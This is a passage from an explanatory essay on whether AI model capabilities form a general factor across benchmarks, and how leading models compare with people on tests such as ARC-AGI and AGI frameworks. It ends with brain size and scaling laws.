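| Study | What it measured | Before | Correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | Average correlation | 0.73 | Keep only the six shortest tests | 0.63 |
| *AGC-Bench* | Share of the largest factor | 81.5% | Remove differences in reasoning | 76.8% |
| Krakauer | Share of the largest component | 90% | Remove the trend over time | 77% |
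| Kearns | Average correlation | 0.64 | Remove the effect of model size | 0.48 |

Each correction weakens the general factor, but none comes close to removing it. Removing the trend would have reduced the correlation to zero in the invented example, but real models that are unusually good at one thing for their date or size still tend to be good at others. After Kearns's correction, the average correlation is about the same as psychologists find between people's scores on different tests.

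Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Before Kearns adjusted for size or changed the scale of the scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns made both changes, the dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But nearly the same three factors appeared when Kearns changed only the scale. The split therefore seems to come from the choice of scale, which is a reason to be careful with any claim about the exact number of abilities models have.

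### What fell in the "fall of G"

The AI models in Krakauer's paper became less alike as they improved. The G in the paper's title is the largest component's share of the variation between models, not a measure of their capability. G fell from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods.

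Krakauer's explanation is that developers in the earlier period all trained bigger networks on more data. Then their methods diverged. Some developers used designs that activate only part of the network for each word, and some trained their models more heavily on code. After September 2024, several developers released reasoning models. In that period the share fell to 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but only four models had scores on all four, too few for a statistical test.

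The correlations may also have fallen because scores got close to 100%. Models then bunch together, and more of the remaining difference between them is luck. Krakauer notes that benchmarks stop being informative at that point. The sample is also tiny, with only seven models per period, and the second component was no larger than random data would produce in any period Krakauer could test. The fall in correlations fits what is known about how developers' methods changed, but these figures alone would not establish it.

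Krakauer also argues that trade-offs lie beneath the general factor, so that knowledge comes at the expense of coding, for example. The evidence is that once the largest component has been subtracted, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. Unfortunately, the subtraction produces almost exactly this result by itself. The largest component here is very close to a plain average of the five scores. After subtracting a model's average from its scores, what is left must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation has to be

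−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25.

The way the benchmarks group together is more informative. After the subtraction, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53). Some models may therefore be slightly better at hard reasoning, and others at carrying out routine steps. This does not show that a developer has to give up one to get the other.

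### One number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the general factor at face value and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a percentage. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. If α is 1, a model with a capability of 2 scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 3.

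This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If Models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and Models B and C on another, Model B's scores connect A and C. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The published index uses a different scale, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

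Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, but theirs explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The prediction errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing real software and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

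Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern with a different method. A principal component analysis of the index's data found one large component that accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. A second component, the "Claudiness" of the title, was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or playing a factory-building game, and bad at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

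In Epoch AI's data, one large component accounts for half of the variation, well below the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied. Even half might be too high, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some of the other half is luck, but some may be real differences that are too small or too rare to show up as a separate component. For instance, if just one model were brilliant at chess, that would hardly affect the components.

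### Deep or contingent

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but benchmark scores don't show why. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

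The two worlds differ in what would happen if a developer did something unusual:

| What happens | In a deep world | In a contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model further on code alone | It also gets better at law and biology | It gets better at code and little else |
| A developer neglects mathematics | Mathematics keeps up with the model's other skills | Mathematics falls behind |
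| Researchers invent a test unlike anything in the training data | Models come out in their usual order | The order changes |

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models turned out not to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. That difference remained in 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

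A gap of three points is small, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart, are 20 points apart on the general index. At that rate, three points is about two months of progress. If mathematics and software engineering had nothing in common, a company that specialised in one would probably be further behind in the other, unless it was also spending heavily on it. It may well have been, but outsiders cannot see how developers divide their budgets.

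Developers' spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world. Epoch AI points out that developers are buying practice environments for particular industries, which would be a waste if every skill improved without targeted training. But they might also buy these environments in a deep world, if practice in accounting, for example, helped with everything else.

The effect of size, by contrast, suggests a general ability. If making a network larger improves its scores on sarcasm, logic and date arithmetic all at once, then one change has raised many abilities without anyone having to work on each of them. Kearns removes the effect of size before looking for general ability, but for this question size may be the general ability, or at least its cause. The data are only correlations, and larger models often get more and better training data as well.

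Epoch AI recommends the third test in the table, but it is difficult to carry out. Nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual for them. The sample is also biased, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than those that confirm the usual ranking.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three tests that psychologists use to examine patients and volunteers. Ten models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in a deep world. Results on one of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, hardly correlated with that average (0.09), but with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is inconclusive. Another test asks the test-taker to search a grid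 of boxes without looking in the same one twice. The models' scores on the version with images ranged from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest possible, which shows that models with similar reputations can be very far apart on a simple task that developers have had no reason to train them for.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, and where it falls matters most for forecasts. Epoch AI sees no reason in principle why developers could not keep adding every useful skill to the training data. But in a contingent world they would have to pay for each improvement separately, so progress would stay broad only as long as they could fund all of them.

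### Shared mistakes

Two models with the same score can get different questions right, so researchers also compare their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

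Some of this agreement would appear in people too, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. But the agreement is a problem whatever its cause, because people often use one model to check another's work. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. They will give the same wrong answer on about a third of those, or about 0.33% of all questions. If instead each model is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they will give the same wrong answer on 3% of all questions. A user who trusts the models when they agree will then miss about nine times as many errors.

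Models' internal representations may also be growing more alike. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and two items are close together if their lists are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether items close together in one network were also close together in another. This agreement increased as models got better, even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. The paper's explanation is that all the networks are learning about the same world. However, the agreement between images and text was still low, at about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

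There are also practical reasons for models to be alike. Krakauer points out that nearly all of them are transformers, that their developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and that every company tries to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. These similarities would also explain why Prunty and colleagues found nearly the same strengths and weaknesses in six systems from two competing companies. As explained earlier, factor analysis misses weaknesses that all the models share. For example, most of the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested did better when a puzzle came as text than as a picture.

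### Equal scores and unequal work

If models were as similar as the index suggests, two with the same score should be about equally useful. Epoch AI could check this on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The tasks require models to find the information they need, use tools and cope with vague instructions. Most benchmarks avoid such work because it is hard to grade. In October 2026 the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%.

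*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were nearly level at the top of the index. Neither model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

Seventeen points is a large gap between two models with almost the same index score, and an employer who used the index to choose between them would not have known about it. But the gap may not be very stable, because the October version had only 11 tasks. If one model failed two of them completely and the other scored 94% on each, the first would end up 17 points behind even if they were equal on the other nine.

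Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite a poor rating in software engineering. Which model is the better worker therefore depends on the skills an employer needs, whereas the index averages over many skills.

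AI systems differ enough to affect which model a company should buy, but the range is narrow. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the same index score as Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. All of these systems can write an essay, debug a program and explain a tax form, but none can be trusted to do a researcher's job unsupervised.

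### Which AI systems vary widely

All the systems in the factor studies are language models, because only a language model can take the tests. A chess engine and the protein predictor AlphaFold each do one task far better than any person, but neither can attempt a reading test.

Including such programs would greatly change the statistics. If ten specialised programs took ten tests, and each scored 100 on its own test and 0 on the other nine, the correlation between any two tests would be −0.11, and there would be no general factor. The general factor in the published studies therefore applies to language models and can't be generalised to AI as a whole. Psychologists make a similar choice when they test only people, but their choice is easier to justify because people were not designed one at a time for different jobs.

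AI systems as a whole vary widely. AlphaFold and a chatbot differ far more in their abilities than any two people do. General-purpose language models also vary widely in overall ability, because old and small models are much worse than new and large ones, but their relative strengths and weaknesses vary less. The leading models have much the same strengths, often make the same mistakes, and differ mainly in how good they are at a few things their developers chose to emphasise.

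The claim that AI systems differ widely from one another is safest when it is about possible AI. Engineers could in principle build a chess engine, a chatbot or a detailed simulation of a human brain, and these would have very little in common. But we can't infer how the next chatbot will behave from the variety of possible machines. As long as companies continue to buy similar chips, train on similar text and compete for the same customers, they will keep building only a small range of the machines that are possible.

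## Humans and AI systems measured on the same tests

Leading language models have much the same strengths and weaknesses as one another, but this does not show that they differ from people. To find out whether they do, researchers have to give people and models the same tests and put the results on a common scale.

### Why one scale is not enough

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, began by adding groups of people to Epoch AI's method, which scores each test-taker's capability and each benchmark's difficulty with a single number. In that version, a model at "domain expert" level matched experts' accuracy on closed-ended test questions, which is much narrower than doing an expert's job.

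A single capability score cannot describe how a person and a model compare if the person does better on one test and the model does better on another. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. Most people do very well on puzzles like these and little better than chance on the science exam, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. In Epoch AI's formula, whoever has the higher capability must have the higher predicted score on every benchmark, so it cannot predict that a person will beat a model on the puzzles and lose to it on the exam. The lab's single scale left out benchmarks that people find easy, which avoided this problem but also removed much of the evidence of what people are good at.

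### How four skills make one predicted score

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single number with four, so that each test-taker has a small strength profile. The predicted score on a benchmark is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where each θ is one of the test-taker's skills, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that skill, d is the benchmark's difficulty, g is the score that pure guessing would earn, and σ is an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch AI's index.

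An invented example with two skills shows how the formula can rank the same test-takers differently on different tests. A person has a skill level of 2 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a machine has 0 in puzzles and 2 in science. A science exam with four options per question has a guessing score of 0.25, a difficulty of 1, and weights of 1.5 for science and 0.2 for puzzles. The machine's predicted score is 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(3 − 1), or 91%, and the person's is 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(0.4 − 1), or 52%. On a puzzle test with the same difficulty, the weights swapped, and a guessing score of 0, the predicted scores are 88% for the person and 35% for the machine.

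Because the formula adds the skills together, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. That is unrealistic for some tests, since a chemist who cannot read the questions will fail a chemistry exam. The lab also tried a version of the formula in which a test requires all of its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The lab chose the number of skills in advance, but not what they were. It fitted the model to the scores, then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended almost exclusively on it. It compared the AI systems with nine human groups, including average people, skilled generalists, domain experts and committees of experts.

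| Axis | Some benchmarks that define it | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, predicting simple physical events from pictures | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, hazardous chemistry and biology, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
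| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests | Below people, but only on paper |

Humans appear to lead on the last axis only because nobody had run its main benchmarks on any model newer than mid-2024. Most of the older models tested already scored around 90%.

AI models outscore human experts on science tests, but these tests measure only part of scientific ability. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists with or studying for a PhD in another field scored 0.22, experts in the right field 0.812 and the best model 0.946. On a test of hazardous chemistry, PhD chemists scored 0.433 and the best model 0.809. The lab notes that these tests reward broad recall across a whole field, whereas a chemist knows one area of chemistry very well. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, even though 2023 chatbots were not fit to run a laboratory. The generalists'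 0.22 is also below the 0.25 expected from guessing. GPQA Diamond uses questions that most non-experts had got wrong, which exaggerates the gap between experts and everyone else.

If recent trends continue, the lab expects AI systems to match domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and to surpass committees of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027.

### How firmly the index places people

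The table of scores behind the index is only 6% full, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different arrangements of skills and weights fit so little data equally well. When the lab ran the calculation without further assumptions, different runs produced different axes. The lab therefore allowed only solutions in which experts were at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. It also favored solutions in which each new model was better than its predecessor, unless the data showed otherwise.

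No expert group had taken any of the three tests that best define fluid intelligence. The finding that experts are still ahead of machines in fluid intelligence therefore depends heavily on the requirement about experts, which assumes that a domain expert is at least as good at visual puzzles as a skilled generalist. This may be true, but the index cannot be used to confirm it.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. They put people much lower on the agentic axis, so machines would soon pass every group on it. They also put people somewhat higher in fluid intelligence, so machines had not yet caught up with the average person. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The index is therefore good evidence that people and machines have differently shaped profiles, but it does not reliably show when machines pass a given group.

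### A human lead that disappeared

ARC Prize's *Results* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a score of 98.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 95.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November 2026. The average person in the lab's data scored 77% on the first set and 60% on the second.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder for machines. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Every leading system scored below 1% when the test launched, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

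The software around a model can greatly change its score. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% this way because the software discarded its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter makes the comparison with humans fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago, but the standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies.

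Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. The baseline represents a typical successful player rather than the best one, but it also excludes everyone who failed the level. An earlier baseline used the second-best player, but a single unlucky choice could then ruin a score, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

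People probably still cost less. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

Smaller models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as an average person, but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% respectively. A model can evidently be good at finding the rule behind a few still pictures, as ARC-AGI-2 requires, but very bad at working out how a game works, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. ARC Prize does not regard even Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-life situations.

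### Ten domains from human psychology

Puzzles and games cover only a small part of what people can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to cover human thinking as a whole. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". They score it on ten domains, each worth 10 points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

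| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A model can earn at most 10 points in each domain, so the total measures how far it falls short of people and ignores superhuman abilities. The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory, like a person with amnesia, could still score 90. GPT-5 would have scored zero if the ten domain scores had been multiplied instead of added.

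Some of these scores are certainly too low for current systems. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The three reasoning points GPT-5 lost were for working out rules from examples and adapting to unstated rules from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 requires much the same skills, so a leading model of late 2026 would probably earn most of those points. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5 when it runs inside software that lets it work as an agent, with the biggest gain in memory.

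Researchers disagree about whether that gain should count. An agent can keep notes or search old conversations, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, as long as the human participants get the same tools. They admit that this changes what some tests measure, since anyone who can search the web no longer needs to remember historical facts.

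Notes can replace memory for facts much better than for know-how, so the human lead in long-term memory has probably shrunk more for facts.

### Ten faculties and a demanding median

Burnell and colleagues instead divide thinking into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. They want test questions kept private, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and outside auditors to check the results. They invented their example profiles because they think several faculties, including metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, still lack good tests.

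Under the framework, a system would count as matching at least half of people if it scored above the human median on all ten faculties. If a general factor accounts for 40% of the variation in each faculty and the rest is independent, only about 6% of people would meet that standard. The other 94% would fall into the framework's category of systems with "significant cognitive weaknesses". People are normally slightly below the median on some faculty, so how far a system falls below the median matters more than whether it does.

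### Six machine profiles and no human one

Prunty and colleagues profiled real systems. Two LLMs rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions required each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, then estimated each system's abilities from the questions it got right.

The AI systems scored highest on factual knowledge, with an average of 5.59, followed by social cognition at 4.08 and language at 4.02. They scored lowest on action planning at 1.99, instrumental reasoning at 1.22 and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, at 0.29. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was an exception in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best system scored 2.37.

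These figures do not establish that machines differ from people in these ways, because nobody gave the questions to people, who might also do worse on the ones about hidden objects. Comparing a system's marks across abilities is also risky, because a demand of 4 on one ability may not be as hard as a demand of 4 on another. The raw results were much more even, with the six systems averaging 46% on questions that required object permanence and 65% on those that required social cognition.

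Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people small subsets of the same questions, since nobody could answer all of them. This would be well worth doing, preferably with newer models, because most of the six tested were small or older and none was among the leaders by late 2026.

### Abilities that leave few traces

One explanation for machines' weaknesses is that their training data shows what people did but not how they thought. A published proof leaves out the author's false starts, and a finished report rarely mentions the moment when its writer noticed a mistake. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that abilities of this kind are hard to learn from text. They list six:

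- metacognition;
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the situation changes;
- lifelong learning;
- abductive reasoning, which means leaping from observations to a new explanation;
- social and common-sense reasoning;
- emotional intelligence.

They add that developers rarely test these abilities. Of 37 benchmarks reported at the launches of three leading models in late 2025, they found that only two, ARC-AGI-2 and a customer service simulation, clearly did so. Developers therefore have little reason to notice or fix the gaps.

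Their main example is a request for a web application with three chess positions in which the player can win in one move. Models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board but often filled it with impossible positions, even though the code already included a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have made sure the puzzles worked.

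Mineault and colleagues also compare how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a worker has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The next table applies their three curves to hypothetical workers who all succeed at half of their one-hour tasks.

| | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 93% | 50% | 6% |
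| AI models since GPT-4 | 87% | 50% | 17% |
| People | 74% | 50% | 32% |

On these curves, people are less reliable than machines at short tasks and more reliable at long ones. Mineault and colleagues believe this is because people notice their mistakes and recover. But the human curve could have the same shape even if nobody recovered from a mistake, because it combines results from people with different levels of skill. If half of a group could do every task and the other half none, the group would succeed 50% of the time at every length. The chess application is better evidence about metacognition.

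The other items on the list have held up to different degrees. In August 2026, about a month before GPT-6 Astra's results, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI series as evidence that machines lack cognitive flexibility. The Erdős proof mentioned earlier shows that humans no longer clearly lead in abductive reasoning in mathematics either. Social reasoning was among the strongest abilities in Prunty and colleagues' profiles, but their tests consist of written questions, which a model may answer by recognising a familiar pattern. The tests don't cover conversation in person, which also involves faces and tones of voice.

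Of the abilities on the list, the evidence that humans outperform AI is therefore strongest for metacognition and lifelong learning. Todd adds that humans are also better at leading a company and at physical jobs like making a sandwich.

Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of people thinking, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts while solving problems, and brain recordings. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. They accept that ordinary AI research might make machines' abilities more even before neuroscience has much effect. The puzzle scores since August make that more likely.

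### Whether machines are becoming more even

Morris and colleagues propose tracking their jaggedness index across versions of a model. On the two tests in their example, Gemini 3 Pro has an index of 0.91. A model that matched GPT-6.2's 98.5% on the visual puzzles and got full marks in the mathematics contest would have an index of 0.50. An index of 0.50 is already close to the value for perfect scores, so these two tests can show little further change.

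In the ten domains measured by Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, performance became slightly less even as it improved. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average domain score rose from 2.7 to 5.7, and the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Mathematics and reading reached the maximum, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

Both results can be right, because the choice of tasks determines which gaps count. Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tasks based on basic mental abilities, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people give to AI. They also recommend comparing how uneven a model's abilities are on tests with how uneven they seem to users, since someone who writes poor instructions may never see the model's best work.

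Leading models seem to have become more even in their performance, at least on puzzles and games that people find easy and a computer can mark. Gaps that developers do not measure could persist longer. Morris and colleagues expect greater evenness to affect jobs. People can work alongside an uneven system by doing what it does badly, but an even one might replace them quite suddenly once it became cheaper than employing them.

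### Tests chosen because machines fail them

Benchmark designers often choose questions that separate people from current machines. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The exam's organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that any of them could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

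Such low scores are weak evidence of how much a model knows in general. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and a model can answer 900 of them. The organisers discard those 900, so the model scores close to zero on the remaining 100. A new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will answer some of those 100 correctly and appear to have made progress.

The selection of ARC-AGI puzzles also favours people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that at least two of them solved each puzzle in the final set. The claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore true by design, and it describes a group's performance rather than an individual's. If eight people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will succeed 99% of the time. A machine that scored 80% would be well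 behind that group even though it outperformed every member by a wide margin.

This kind of selection is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is misleading to treat the results as a fair sample of what people and machines can do.

### Which humans the machines are compared with

Researchers have published several human scores for ARC-AGI-1. Morris and colleagues use an average of 64.2%, the lab uses 77%, and two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. These scores come from different people and possibly different sets of puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, which is above the average person by the first baseline and below by the second.

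Some of the lab's other human baselines rest on even less evidence. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the baseline for skilled generalists is the 40% scored by one computer science student who did not especially like mathematics. The baseline for domain experts is the 90% scored by one person who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the visual physics test, the baseline for average people comes from three volunteers. For two benchmarks in law and finance, the score given for a committee of experts is not a test result but the rate at which experts agreed with one another.

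The lab says better human baselines would do more than anything else to narrow its forecasts. They would also be cheap by the standards of AI research. At ARC Prize's rate of $115 per session, 500 people could each take a 90-minute test for $57,500, plus any bonuses.

### Unevenness from the machine's side

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" because a machine counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. The comparison can be reversed. In the invented table at the start, the person had a spread of 0.07 and Machines A, B and C each had a spread of 2.06.

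If the three machines are the baseline instead, the person's marks become −3.15, −2.27, 0.13 and 1.02, and their spread rises to 1.70. Each machine's spread falls to zero, because all three have the same pattern. The person now appears more uneven than the machines, although nobody's performance has changed.

The choice of tests has a similar bias. Both ten-part frameworks start from what people can do, so abilities that people lack count for little in either. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly as examples. A human baseline is still right for an employer who wants to know whether a machine can take over a person's job. It is less suitable for finding everything a machine could do, because the most surprising abilities may be ones nobody thought to test in people.

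## How performance grows with size, data, time and copies

A single test compares people and machines only with the resources each had at the time. To find out which would do better if both had more neurons, more to read or another week, researchers can plot performance against one resource at a time. The curves for people and machines may differ in starting point, slope or ceiling. A low starting point matters least because adding more of the resource makes up for it, while adding more won't raise a low ceiling.

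### Bigger brains

Animals with more neurons tend to be better at solving new problems, but there are large exceptions. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by turning brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The figures in the next table come from *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) and, for the elephant, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

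| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 14 million |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, so Herculano-Houzel attributes human abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex. Pilot whales are a problem for this explanation. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. The paper used a different counting method, which may explain part of the difference.

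The number of neurons an animal gains from a larger brain also depends on how its brain is built. A rodent with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger. A primate with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms.

People with larger brains score only slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, which means that volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average scores about 3.6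 IQ points higher on average, and some of that may come from things that affect both brain size and scores, such as childhood nutrition.

Adults can't use this relationship to get better at anything, but developers can choose a model's size before training, and they have made models thousands of times larger than early ones.

### A formula for bigger models

Developers usually measure what a larger model gains by its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 at one point and 0.1 at another, its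 loss over the two would be (0.69 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.5. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

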